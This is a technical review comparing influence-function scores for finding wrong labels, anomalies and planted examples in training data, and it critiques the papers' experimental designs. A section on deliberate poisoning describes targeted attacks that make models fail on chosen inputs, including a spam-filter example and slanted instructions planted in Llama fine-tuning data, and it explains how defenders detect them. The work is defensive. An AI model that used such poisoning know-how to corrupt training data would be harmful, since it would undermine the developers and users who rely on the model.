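*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu et al., 2025) measured detection of wrong labels directly on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Standard estimators of validation influence did poorly after the network had finished training on the wrong labels. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, the AUC was 65.8% for LiSSA, 65.7% for TracIn and 55.5% for DataInf.

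The team's alternative first tunes the trained model on a clean validation set. It looks for a flat minimum, where the validation loss stays low even if the parameters shift a little. It then scores each training example by

g(z)ᵀ H_V⁻¹ g(z)

where H_V is the Hessian of the validation loss and the gradient comes from the tuned model. The paper presents this as an influence on the validation set, but the formula has the example's own gradient on both sides, as self-influence does. The validation data enter only through the tuned parameters and the Hessian. On the worst version of CIFAR-10N, this score had an AUC of 96.5%.

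The ordinary formula for validation influence gave an AUC of only 41.5% on a tuned model, which is worse than guessing. Tuning had brought the average validation gradient close to zero, and the ordinary formula multiplies every example's gradient by that average. The squared form does not have this problem. A model tuned on trusted labels should also give less probability to the wrong labels it had memorized, which makes those examples' gradients large again.

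The result suggests that trusted data can be useful for correcting the model before computing a form of self-influence, as well as being a target for measuring harm. Ye and colleagues compared their score with other influence estimators, but not with the loss on each training label after the same tuning. If a tuned model simply has a high loss on the wrong labels, ranking by loss might work nearly as well.

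## Experiments with other kinds of corruption

The only corruption planted in the direct comparisons was wrong labels and wrong answers, mostly spread over the whole dataset. Myrtakis and colleagues compared four influence scores on a wider range of corruption: wrong labels, errors confined to one class, rare classes, images from other datasets and damaged images.

### Four scores with one estimator

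All four scores came from TracIn, computed from the last layer and summed over training. One was self-influence. The other three each combined a training example's influences on the individual validation examples in a different way.

- Summed influence adds them up. It ranks examples in the same order as averaged validation influence.
- Average absolute influence ignores the signs before averaging. It measures how strongly an example affects the validation data, but not whether it helps or harms.
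- Class-based influence combines the numbers separately for each class of validation examples and keeps the lowest result. It comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, who found that a mislabelled example does most of its harm to its true class.

The team used three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST) and three tabular datasets (Jannis, Forest Cover and Epsilon). They drew a random tenth of each, trained on 80% of that sample and kept the rest as validation data, which they assumed to be clean. They fine-tuned networks for the image data that were pretrained on other images, or in one case on CIFAR-10 itself, and trained three kinds of network from scratch for the tabular data.

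In the main experiments, the researchers corrupted 10% of the training data, so a random ranking would have had an average F1 of 10%. They repeated each test with five random seeds.

Self-influence was the best of the four at finding uniform label noise, on both images and tables. Summed influence was the worst overall.

### Influence cancellation or a reversed ranking?

Myrtakis and colleagues attribute the poor result of summed influence to influence cancellation. Suppose a training set contains a cat labelled "dog". Training on it makes the model worse at recognizing other cats but may make it better at recognizing dogs, because it strengthens the link between furry animals and the label "dog". In the sum, the improvement on dogs offsets some of the harm on cats. Other classes mostly add noise. Nguyen and colleagues found that a correct example's influence on another class is usually close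 to zero, and otherwise positive about as often as negative.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The mislabelled cat has an influence of −10 on a validation cat, +5 on a validation dog and 0 on a validation ship. A correctly labelled cat has influences of +4, −2 and 0.

| Score | Mislabelled cat | Correct cat | Suspicious values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 12.5 | 2 | High |
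| Summed influence | −5 | +2 | Low |
| Average absolute influence | 5 | 2 | High |
| Class-based influence | −10 | −2 | Low |

Every score in the table separates the two cats if the reviewer starts from the correct end of the ranking. But Myrtakis and colleagues ranked all four scores from high to low because they assumed that corrupted examples get higher values. That assumption contradicts their own definitions, in which positive influence means an example helps and negative influence means it harms. Unless their code reverses the sign, summed influence put the most harmful examples at the bottom of the list. Class-based influence has the same problem, since Nguyen and colleagues rank it from low to high.

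Complete cancellation should bring the scores of wrong and correct examples close together, leaving F1 near the 10% of a random ranking. A reversed ranking should put the errors at the end of the list, leaving F1 near zero. The paper does not report results with the order reversed, but its code is public, so this would be easy to check.

Results from other teams suggest that cancellation is a real problem for TracIn. In the appendix on GEX, TracIn influence on the test set did only a little better than chance. If a useful score had simply been ranked in reverse, it would have done worse than chance, so cancellation is the likelier explanation. But cancellation does not always ruin the score. With Diff-In, validation influence found most of the planted errors on CIFAR-100, even though it was averaged over 100 classes.

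The four-score test is therefore good evidence that self-influence finds uniform label noise, but weak evidence that it does so better than validation influence. Of the validation-based scores, the test ranked only average absolute influence in the right direction. This score also avoids cancellation, but it cannot distinguish a very harmful example from a very helpful one.

### The effect of the corruption rate

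Myrtakis and colleagues also varied the share of corrupted examples from 1% to 30%. The F1 of self-influence was higher when more labels were wrong, and they describe the score as effective when more than 10% are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same trend with validation influence as they raised the error rate from 5% to 20%.

F1 can be higher when more labels are wrong, even if the scores are no better at telling wrong labels from correct ones. Suppose that 90% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones score above some threshold. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 10% wrong labels, a reviewer who checks everything above the threshold finds 900 errors and has 180 false alarms, for an F1 of 87%. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, the same threshold gives 90 errors and 198 false alarms, and F1 falls to 46%. The scores separate the two groups equally well in both cases, but correct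 examples outnumber errors 99 to 1 in the second case, compared with 9 to 1 in the first, so a larger share of the examples above the threshold are false alarms.

AUC does not depend on the corruption rate in this way. In the GEX experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AUC of TracIn self-influence was five to seven points lower with 30% of the labels corrupted than with 10%. The two rates come from separate tests, which may have differed in other ways, but one would expect a decline because each additional wrong label weakens the evidence that the others are wrong.

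The decline is modest because uniform errors are scattered across the wrong labels. In the exact calculation, self-influence broke down when half of the readings were wrong in the same way. With ten classes and 30% uniform noise, 70% of the cats are still labelled "cat" and only about 3.3% carry each wrong label, so the correct label is 21 times as common as any wrong one.

The same score can look weak on a fairly clean dataset and strong on a very noisy one. A developer who expects 1% of the labels to be wrong should not rely on a detection rate or precision from an experiment where 20% were wrong.

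### Errors confined to one class

When Myrtakis and colleagues relabelled members of only one class as another, self-influence did substantially worse, especially with networks trained from scratch. There are two plausible reasons, which the experiment does not separate. The dataset contained fewer errors, which by itself lowers F1. The errors also all went the same way, forming a consistent pattern that the network could learn. A pretrained network may be less prone to learning this pattern because it can tell the two classes apart before it sees the wrong labels.

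Jørgensen and colleagues studied the same kind of error with a form of validation influence. They were interested in labelling bias, where annotators make more mistakes on one group than on others. They kept only the 4s and 9s from MNIST, 11,791 training images, and relabelled 20% of the 9s (about 1,190 images) as 4s. They then trained a network with three convolutional layers and computed each training image's average influence on the test images that the network misclassified. To make this practical, they used only the diagonal of the Hessian.

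At a threshold of 0.5 on the paper's scale, the score flagged almost 90% of the images with flipped labels but only 0.40% of the correctly labelled images. That is about 1,070 wrong labels and 42 false alarms, for a precision of about 96%.

Some of this success comes from the experiment's design. The team tried several networks and chose the one that the flipped labels harmed most clearly, and validation influence works best when the harm is visible. They also knew which labels were wrong when they examined thresholds, whereas a developer would have to guess which threshold to use. They did not compute self-influence, so the result cannot show which score handles one-sided errors better.

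The score worked less well on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The task was to recognize pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the team changed 20% of the positive labels to negative. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and used the Hessian of its last layer only. The mislabelled images again had more harmful scores on average, but many correctly labelled images scored just as badly.

For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had flipped labels, which the team considers better than chance. If about half of the training images were positive, then 10% of all labels were flipped, and ten random images would include at least three with flipped labels about 7% of the time. The result from this single test image is therefore weak evidence. Some of the other harmful images were scans with odd patterns or artifacts, which a reviewer might also want to see.

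### Choosing the held-out examples

Averaging over only the misclassified test images makes the score more sensitive to harm. The length of a test image's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so it is about 90 times as large when that probability is 10% as when it is 99%. But if the model is right 99% of the time, there are 99 correctly classified images for each misclassified one, and at these probabilities their gradients add up to about the same length as the gradient of the misclassified image. Leaving them out removes about half of the total, and with it much of the opportunity for positive and negative influences to cancel.

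How harmful a mislabelled image looks also depends on which mistakes the model makes on the test set. A 9 labelled "4" makes the model worse on test 9s that it misreads as 4s, but better on test 4s that it misreads as 9s. If the test set contained mostly 4s, these mislabelled 9s could look harmless or even useful.

An even greater danger is that the test labels share the bias. Jørgensen and colleagues flipped only training labels, so when the model classified a test 9 as a 4, it really was wrong. In practice, the same annotators often label both sets. If they had also labelled some test 9s as 4s, the model would be marked wrong whenever it correctly classified one of these as a 9, and the flipped training images would appear to help correct it. Their influence would then change sign, and the method would lead users to keep them. Self-influence avoids this failure because it uses no held-out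 labels, but it is still vulnerable to training errors that support one another.

### Rare classes, foreign images and damaged images

In tests on classifiers by Myrtakis and colleagues, none of the four scores reliably detected any of the three kinds of anomaly they planted. These results give little support to the idea that self-influence works well for detecting outliers in classifiers' training data.

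In another experiment, most members of one class were removed from each tabular dataset to make the remaining ones rare. Self-influence and average absolute influence found these rare examples in Epsilon, which has only two classes. In Jannis and Forest Cover, which have more classes, the F1 of all four scores was close to zero. The network had not learned the rare class in any of the three datasets. FT-Transformer, one of the models, correctly classified 0.5% of the rare examples in Epsilon and none in the other two datasets.

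Self-influence from a single early epoch (one pass through the training data) detected rare examples much better than the summed score, which had lost this signal. After the first of ten epochs with FT-Transformer, it found every rare example in Jannis and had an F1 of about 0.6 in Forest Cover.

This may happen because a network first learns how common each class is. It soon gives the rare class almost no probability, so its error on every example of that class is near the maximum, while its errors on other examples are still moderate. Later in training, it becomes confident about the common classes, and its confident mistakes on ordinary but difficult examples produce gradients just as large.

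The result is promising but hard to use. It comes from one kind of network and two datasets, and the team could tell which epoch worked best only because they already knew which examples were anomalous. Counting the examples in each class would be a much simpler way to find this kind of anomaly, because the rare examples have the correct labels.

The foreign images were harder to detect. The team added pictures from one class of clothing to MNIST and CIFAR-10, and pictures of one digit to Fashion-MNIST. They gave each added group a single label from the dataset it joined. A fine-tuned ResNet-20 learned these labels with 100% accuracy on the foreign images in all three datasets, and no score separated them from the rest. The scores also failed to find images that the team had damaged with stripes or changes in brightness but left correctly labeled.

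Both failures are consistent with the close link between last-layer TracIn and the size of the network's error. If the network confidently classifies an image, the error is close to zero, however strange the image looks. TracIn also lacks the isolation factor that the inverse Hessian supplies.

An influence function with a good inverse Hessian might therefore do better on single anomalies, but the team did not test one. It would probably still do poorly on the groups of clothing pictures, because the pictures in each group mask one another.

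### Anomalies in generative models

Researchers have used self-influence to find foreign images in the training data of models that learn without labels. *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2021) adapted TracIn to a generative model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. The loss depends mainly on how much the reconstruction differs from the original.

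They added 1,000 images of handwritten characters from EMNIST to MNIST, and 1,000 images of faces to CIFAR-10. They ranked all the training images by self-influence at the final checkpoint. The area under the detection curve, which plots the share of added images found against the share of data inspected, was 0.887 for the characters and 0.760 for the faces. Random selection would give about 0.5.

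These areas also give the average position of the foreign images in the ranking. The added characters were on average 11% of the way down the list, around position 6,900 of 61,000, and the faces were on average 24% of the way down, around position 12,200 of 51,000. A reviewer would find many more foreign images than by chance, but would also have to look through thousands of ordinary ones.

Myrtakis and colleagues' experiments did not confirm this result for classifiers. The difference probably comes from the loss. A generative model has to reproduce the whole image, so an unfamiliar shape raises its loss directly, whereas a classifier only has to produce the label and can easily learn to label every shoe a "7".

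Using the generative approach, Kong and Chaudhuri found that images with high self-influence also tended to have a high loss, so ranking by self-influence may differ little from ranking by loss. Many of these images were bright or high in contrast. Images with simple shapes or plain backgrounds had low self-influence, so the method would probably miss a blank image.

Removing the highest-ranked images barely improved the model. Removing eight images reduced the average loss on MNIST test images by 1.4%, from 0.00424 to 0.00418, and removing 1,024 also resulted in a loss of 0.00418.

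Kong and Chaudhuri calculated self-influence exactly for some simpler models of how data are distributed. One of them, a kernel density estimator, places a small bump of probability on every training example and adds up the bumps. Self-influence in this model is highest where the data are sparsest, as an anomaly score should be.

Another model estimates the density around an example from the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, counting the example itself as the first. Under this model, examples in an isolated cluster of exactly k members have the highest self-influence. If one member is removed, the k-th nearest neighbour is now far outside the cluster, so the estimated density drops sharply. If the cluster had one more member, the same removal would barely change the estimate. In a demonstration with k set to 10, a cluster of ten examples had the highest self-influence, ahead of a cluster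 of five. Whether self-influence exposes a group of anomalies can therefore depend on the size of the group and the type of model, as well as on how unusual the members are.

### Deliberate poisoning

Attackers can exploit both the masking of similar examples and the dependence on held-out data. In a targeted attack, planted examples make the model fail on particular inputs and leave its other predictions almost unchanged. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, studied how to find such examples.

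Their simplest test used 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". A network trained without the zeros classified new zeros as frogs or airplanes about equally often, while one trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 images together determined the prediction. Yet when the team estimated which training images had most influenced the prediction on a new zero, none of the standard methods consistently ranked the handwritten zeros in the top five, and the influence function ranked frogs highest.

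The planted zeros scored low because the network learned them easily. They looked alike and shared a label, and the network's loss on them was typically several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. Their gradients were therefore very small, like those of memorized labels. Methods that used checkpoints did up to ten times better than methods that used only the final model, because the loss on the zeros was still high early in training.

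Hammoudeh and Lowd corrected the problem by dividing each gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction. Two examples then strongly influence each other if their gradients point the same way, even if both gradients are tiny. With this change, the five highest-ranked images were consistently planted zeros. In tests of real attacks on image, text and speech models, the best version often found all the planted examples without flagging any clean ones.

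This correction cannot improve TracIn self-influence. Every gradient points in the same direction as itself, so after the division all training examples would have the same self-influence. The method has to compare each training example with a different example that the attack affects.

An ordinary validation set may not contain any of the examples an attacker targets. In that case, validation influence measures the effect on predictions that the attacker meant to leave unchanged. Even if one of 1,000 validation examples is a target, and a planted training example has an influence of −5 on it, this contributes only −0.005 to the average, and influence on the other 999 can easily hide it.

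Hammoudeh and Lowd examine each held-out input separately instead of averaging influence across them. Most predictions depend weakly on many training examples, but the prediction for an attack's target depends strongly on an unusually large number of them. After finding a target, the method removes the training examples with exceptional influence on it. The method uses the model's own predictions in place of true labels, so it does not need a trusted validation set.

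However, the defender still has to include a target among the inputs they examine. This is easier when the attack is triggered by a marker that can appear in many inputs, since finding one such input is enough to disable the attack on nearly all the others. It is harder when the attacker has a narrow aim, as in the paper's example of a retailer who corrupts a spam filter so that it blocks a competitor's emails. Held-out data without any emails from that competitor would not reveal the attack.

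## How far the scores depend on the trained model and the validation set

Training the same network twice on the same data, but in a different order, produces two models that give different scores. The scores also depend on which layers and checkpoints the gradients come from. Validation influence depends on the held-out examples too, and a small share of wrong labels among them can cancel most of it.

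### Training the same data again

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST, then repeated the training with only the first two images of the digit 1 swapped in order. The first image was highly influential when it came early in training and much less so when it came later. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn also selected quite different sets of examples when the team reshuffled the data.

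Averaging over many runs does not fully solve the problem. Suppose removing example A raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing example B raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine. The average gain is the same, but a developer who retrains once should remove A, while one who trains many models and keeps the best should remove B.

Panda and colleagues therefore define influence through a hypothesis test. Imagine training many models with an example and many without it, then guessing from each model's test loss which group it belongs to. Let α be the share of models trained with the example that one wrongly puts in the other group, and β the share of wrong guesses about the models trained without it. The influence is

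μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing at random gives a μ of 0. If both error rates are 16%, μ is about 2, which means that the two groups of losses form bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The sign gives the direction of the effect. The bell curve is a reasonable assumption because training consists of many small steps, and the sum of many small random effects tends towards that shape.

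Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the team's algorithm, f-INE, takes its measurements during one run. After each pass through the data, it computes the gradient product between the test example and a random batch that includes the training example, and does the same for a batch without it. A hundred passes give a hundred values of each kind. To remove trends that all the values share, the algorithm subtracts the values computed on a second model trained alongside the first. It then tries every threshold for separating the two kinds of values and keeps the largest μ.

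Using the passes of one run is much faster than using separate runs, but it measures something slightly different, because variation between passes may not match variation between runs. Keeping the largest of many noisy estimates also tends to exaggerate the influence of examples that have almost none.

Self-influence uses the training example itself as the test example. With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, f-INE's detection rate was on average 13.85% better than TRAK's and 3.83% better than that of influence functions, but only 0.05% better than TracIn's. On CIFAR-10, f-INE beat TRAK by 10.21% and influence functions by 14.04%, but was again about level with TracIn. So taking randomness into account, as f-INE does, barely improved on TracIn self-influence for finding wrong labels.

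f-INE helped more with influence on held-out data. The team added 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden to a set of training instructions, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and measured influence on ten test questions about him. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the slanted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn that averages the cosine similarity between gradients over checkpoints. Across three training runs, f-INE's scores varied 64% less than LESS's, relative to their size.

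For example, LESS gave one slanted story a score of only 0.04, because the story's average gradient similarity was nearly the same as that of the other data. At a few checkpoints, however, its similarity was far outside the usual range, and f-INE gave it a score of 2.64.

Effects at different checkpoints can cancel each other out in influence on held-out data, but not in TracIn self-influence. That may be why f-INE outperformed averaging in one test but not in the other, although the two tests also used different models and kinds of corruption.

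### Which layers to use

Computing gradients for every parameter of a language model takes a lot of memory, so researchers often use only some of its layers. *First is Better than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) recommended the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers. The paper argued that training examples often push the same parameter in opposite directions, so it barely moves during training, but its large gradients still add to the influence scores. This happens least in the embedding layer.

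In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested that recommendation on eight language tasks. They flipped 20% of the labels in samples of up to 4,500 training examples, fine-tuned four models, and computed influence on 500 validation examples with TracIn, DataInf and the cosine between gradients. They then removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence and retrained. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

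The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with accuracy after retraining. In most models, an early or middle attention layer, where the model combines information from different words, worked best. The table lists the layers that worked best when the scores were averaged, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Attention layers | Best layers | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
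| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 18–23 | DataInf |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | 4–7 | DataInf |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 28 | 7–13 | Cosine, DataInf |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 8–15 | DataInf |

Vitel and Chhabra found that the last layer, which outputs the label, was generally the worst for computing influence. On Mistral 7B, the best layers gave accuracies 10–15% higher than the worst ones. This matters for the earlier comparisons because several used only the last layer, including the test in which summed influence did worst of four scores. But Nguyen and colleagues cite two studies in which the last layer worked as well as all the layers together, or better. Vitel and Chhabra did not compute self-influence, so their results do not show whether it depends on the layer in the same way.

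Llama was an exception, because no combination of layer and estimator did better than removing 30% of the examples at random. The mislabelled examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking, so many of them were scored as very helpful.

### Combining scores over validation examples

A single validation example can dominate a training example's average influence. Suppose a mislabelled sentence has an influence of −1 on nine validation sentences and +20 on a tenth. Its average influence is +1.1, so it looks helpful, although it harms nine of the ten.

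Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives to averaging, Rank and Vote. Rank orders all the training examples by their influence on each validation example, then adds up the ranks. For each validation example, Vote gives k votes to the most harmful training example, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. The sentence above would get many votes from the nine examples it harms and lose none because of the tenth. When several layers are used, Vote assigns votes separately for each layer.

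Vote usually worked better than averaging for TracIn and DataInf. On Mistral 7B, DataInf on the first eight layers beat other settings in 69% of comparisons with averaging and 84% with Vote. TracIn on the last layer rose from twelfth place to a tie for first, so the last layer did contain useful information that was lost in averaging. Vote made the cosine method worse on the same model, perhaps because the cosine already prevents large gradients from dominating.

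Rank and Vote also exclude validation examples that the model misclassifies. Jørgensen and colleagues used only the misclassified ones, which makes harm easier to see but depends more on the validation labels being correct.

In the experiments, higher detection rates tended to go with higher accuracy after retraining. The correlation was between 0.4 and 0.7 with averaging. With Vote on Mistral 7B, it was 0.8 for TracIn and 0.9 for DataInf.

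### Influence within and between classes

The class-based score from the previous section avoids much of the cancellation by keeping each class of validation examples separate. The last layer shows why this works. Since a gradient there is the model's error multiplied by the layer's inputs, or features, the gradient product of two examples is

(product of their errors) × (product of their features)

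Suppose a network with ten classes gives the true class of every image a probability of 91% and each other class 1%. The table shows the first factor for two training images and three correctly labelled validation images.

| Training image | Validation cat | Validation dog | Validation ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled "cat" | +0.009 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Cat labelled "dog" | −0.091 | +0.099 | −0.001 |

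*Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) shows that, with N classes, a correctly labelled example has N − 1 times as much effect on its own class as on any other class. With ten classes, for example, a correctly labelled cat has nine times as much effect on cats as on any other class.

The mislabelled cat harms predictions on cats and helps predictions on dogs about equally. Each row of the table sums to zero over all ten classes, so an average over the classes would contain no information if all the images had equally similar features. The averaged score works only because a cat's features resemble other cats' more than dogs', which gives the −0.091 more weight than the +0.099.

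Nguyen and colleagues use the same two factors to explain why influence between classes is unstable. For two correctly labelled examples of one class, the product of the errors is always positive, so the sign of the influence depends only on the features. For examples of different classes, both factors can change sign, and the influence is often so close to zero that a slight change in the model reverses its sign.

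Tests of the class-based score used three text-classification datasets and CoNLL-2003, where the task is to mark the names of people, places and organizations. In one CoNLL-2003 test, ranking by the plain gradient product found 13,106 wrongly labelled words, and the class-based version found 14,993, or 14% more. The gain was largest for the "miscellaneous" category, at 40%, and smallest for places, at under 2%. The class-based versions of influence functions and TracIn also found more errors and varied less than the originals, but the class-based version of the cosine method was no better than the original.

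### Using the features alone

Dang and colleagues drop the errors from the product and keep the features. For each training example, their method finds the most similar examples in a validation sample of 1,000, counts how many share its label, and treats a low count as suspicious. They compared it with several forms of validation influence and with the model's confidence in each label.

The experiments used BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned on web-search snippets in eight classes and on positive and negative IMDB film reviews. The planted errors were random, class-dependent or "concentrated", meaning that a dense cluster of similar examples was relabelled. The table gives test accuracy after the 20% most suspicious examples were removed and the model was retrained.

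| Method | Snippets, random | Snippets, class-dependent | Snippets, concentrated | IMDB, random | IMDB, class-dependent | IMDB, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 88.6 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 86.0 |
| Influence function | 83.2 | 81.7 | 79.5 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 87.1 |
| TracIn | 85.5 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 90.2 | 91.1 | 82.9 |
| Confidence in the label | 86.1 | 87.4 | 78.0 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 86.7 |
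| Similar features (cosine) | 89.4 | 85.0 | 81.5 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 87.8 |

Removing examples by validation influence mostly made the model worse on the snippets. Similarity was the only one of these methods that raised accuracy in all six tests, but it has trouble with concentrated errors. When 5% of the snippet labels were wrong, its detection accuracy was 85% for random errors but only 48% for concentrated ones.

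The IMDB results also show roughly how much chance affects accuracy. IMDB has only two classes, so a wrong label can only be the other class, and random and class-dependent errors are the same. Yet TracIn's accuracy differed by 0.9 points between the two tests, and accuracy without any removal differed by 0.5. Most of the gaps between methods on IMDB are no larger than these differences.

The comparison does not include self-influence. Confidence in the label is the closest substitute, since last-layer self-influence also depends heavily on the model's error. Confidence did better than TracIn validation influence in five of the six tests.

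### Errors in predicting the validation loss

Estimating influence takes two steps. The first is to predict how the parameters would shift without the training example, and the second is to predict how that shift would change the validation loss. Most research on estimators is aimed at improving the first step, for example by approximating the inverse Hessian more accurately. Ye and colleagues argue that the second step is the bigger problem when the training labels are noisy.

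The usual formula multiplies the parameter shift caused by removing a training example by the slope of the validation loss, and ignores the curvature. Suppose removing a harmful example shifts a parameter by 0.1, in a direction where the validation loss has a downward slope of 0.1. The formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.01. With a curvature of 1, the loss is ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 higher than predicted, so it still falls. With a curvature of 10, it is 0.05 higher than predicted, so it rises by 0.04 and the estimate has the wrong sign.

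Ye and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often the sign is wrong, under the assumption that the average scores of helpful and harmful examples have the right signs:

share of wrong signs ≤ exp(−2s²/R²)

Here s is a lower bound on the size of those two averages, and R is the highest validation loss near the trained parameters. If s equals R, at most 14% of the signs are wrong. If s is half of R, the limit is 61%, which is a weak guarantee. To lower R, the team tunes the model to a flat minimum on clean validation data before scoring.

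The table gives the AUC for natural labelling errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. "Epoch 60" means that the team used the checkpoint from that epoch instead of the final one, from epoch 100.

| Method | Aggregate | Random | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 59.7 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 57.5 |
| LiSSA, epoch 60 | 63.7 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 54.0 |
| DataInf | 58.5 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| DataInf, epoch 60 | 63.3 | 73.9 | 81.4 | 51.0 |
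| GEX | 87.4 | 91.1 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Tuned on validation data | 95.2 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 89.8 |
| Tuned to a flat minimum | 96.1 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 90.8 |

The earlier checkpoint improved results on CIFAR-10N by up to 26 points but lowered the AUC on CIFAR-100N. The team chose it because it gave the best results on the known errors. A developer could not choose a checkpoint this way without already knowing the errors.

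Flatness added about one point or less. The squared form of the score mattered far more than flatness or the choice of Hessian. On the worst version of CIFAR-10N, replacing the validation Hessian with the training Hessian lowered the AUC of the squared form by only half a point, to 95.9%. Flatness was more useful for correcting labels. When the team used the score to choose a new label for each image in CIFAR-100N, 70.6% of the labels were right with a flat minimum, compared with 58.1% with ordinary tuning.

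These results show that the remedy works but are weaker evidence for the explanation. The theorem is about positive and negative signs, while the team's own score is never negative. Fading after memorization could also explain why the usual estimates do badly late in training.

Self-influence does not use the validation loss, so the curvature of that loss cannot distort it. But it does require predicting how the loss on the example itself will change, and that loss can also curve sharply.

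Ignoring curvature can give validation influence the wrong sign, because the slope term for a harmful example is negative and the curvature term is positive. In self-influence, both terms are positive where the loss curves upwards, so ignoring curvature makes the score too small but does not change its sign. Memorized errors can still end up too low in the ranking. Ye and colleagues did not test the usual estimators of self-influence, so their table does not show how large this effect is.

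### The size of the validation set

Validation sets do not seem to need many examples when there are few classes. Ye and colleagues reduced theirs from 10,000 images to 1,000 on the worst version of CIFAR-10N, and the AUC of LiSSA fell from 65.8% to 64.8%. The AUC of their own score fell more, from 96.5% to 93.7%, probably because tuning a whole network takes more data than estimating one average gradient.

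Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of trusted examples per class from 10 to 1,000 and found no clear trend. They suggest that correctly labelled examples of one class have gradients in nearly the same direction, so a few are enough.

Which examples are in the validation set may matter more than how many there are. With the plain gradient product, the share of errors in the top fifth of the ranking moved up and down between 64% and 78% as the set grew. With the cosine method, which ignores gradient length, the share stayed at about 78%. This fits the team's explanation that a few trusted examples with very long gradients can dominate the plain product.

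Dang and colleagues found that the similarity method's detection accuracy did rise as they increased the validation sample from 100 to 1,500 examples. The method relies on validation examples that closely resemble each training example, and a larger sample is more likely to contain them.

### Wrong labels in the validation set

A few wrong validation labels can distort the scores much more than a small validation set does. In the earlier logistic regression example, the model gives the true class a probability of 95%, and a wrong label reverses the gradient and makes it 19 times as long. If the inputs are similar, one wrong label cancels the gradients of 19 correct ones, so the average validation gradient vanishes when 5% of the labels are wrong and points the wrong way when more are. If the model gives the true class a probability of 99%, the average vanishes when only 1% of the labels are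 wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a noisy reference set on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They drew the set at random from the corrupted training data instead of using trusted examples. The table gives the percentage of inspected examples that were errors.

| Score | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 15% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient product | 75.3 | 59.4 | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| Class-based gradient product | 73.9 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

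The plain score still worked at the very top of the ranking but got worse quickly further down. In the top fifth, the class-based score found almost twice as many errors as the plain score.

A likely reason is that the class-based score groups the reference examples by their given labels. A dog mislabelled "cat" and the real cats in its group all push the model towards the label "cat", so their errors do not cancel. The mislabelled examples only make the group's features less typical of cats.

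The test may exaggerate how much the same share of wrong labels would hurt in a separate validation set. The average training gradient is close to zero after training, so a random sample of the training data gives the plain score a weak signal in any case.

### An unrepresentative validation set

Even a correctly labelled validation set can give misleading scores if its mix of classes is wrong. Suppose the features of the cat labelled "dog" in the table of error products match those of dogs half as well as those of cats. With equal numbers of cats and dogs in the validation set, the harm of 0.091 outweighs the benefit of about 0.050. With twice as many dogs as cats, the benefit rises to about 0.099, and the mislabelled cat looks slightly helpful.

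The class-based score avoids this problem by averaging within each class before choosing the lowest result. But it cannot measure harm to a class missing from the validation set. It also cannot correct for validation examples that are unusual within their class, like the trusted delivery times whose average was slightly too high and hid a typing error. These problems don't affect self-influence, which is calculated without the validation set.

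## Naturally occurring errors and rare correct examples

An image of a cat can have high self-influence because it is mislabelled "chair", or because it is correctly labelled but shows a breed that appears nowhere else in the training set. A developer should correct the first label and keep the second. Experiments with planted errors are of little use for studying this problem, because they count every flagged example with an unchanged label as a false alarm, whether or not it is useful for training.

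### Memorized examples that improve accuracy

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much image classifiers gain from the examples they memorize. They define memorization as

memorization of z = P(correct on z, trained with z) − P(correct on z, trained without z)

where "correct" means that the model predicts the label in the dataset. This is self-influence in terms of accuracy instead of loss, averaged over the randomness of training. Measuring it by leave-one-out to within about 0.1 would take roughly 100 training runs per example, or five million for a dataset of 50,000 images.

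Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was therefore in the training data of about 2,800 networks and missing from the other 1,200. If the networks trained on an image predict its label 95% of the time and the others 15%, its memorization is the difference, 0.8. The same networks can be used to estimate the memorization of every image and how much each training image changes the accuracy on each test image. For ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks.

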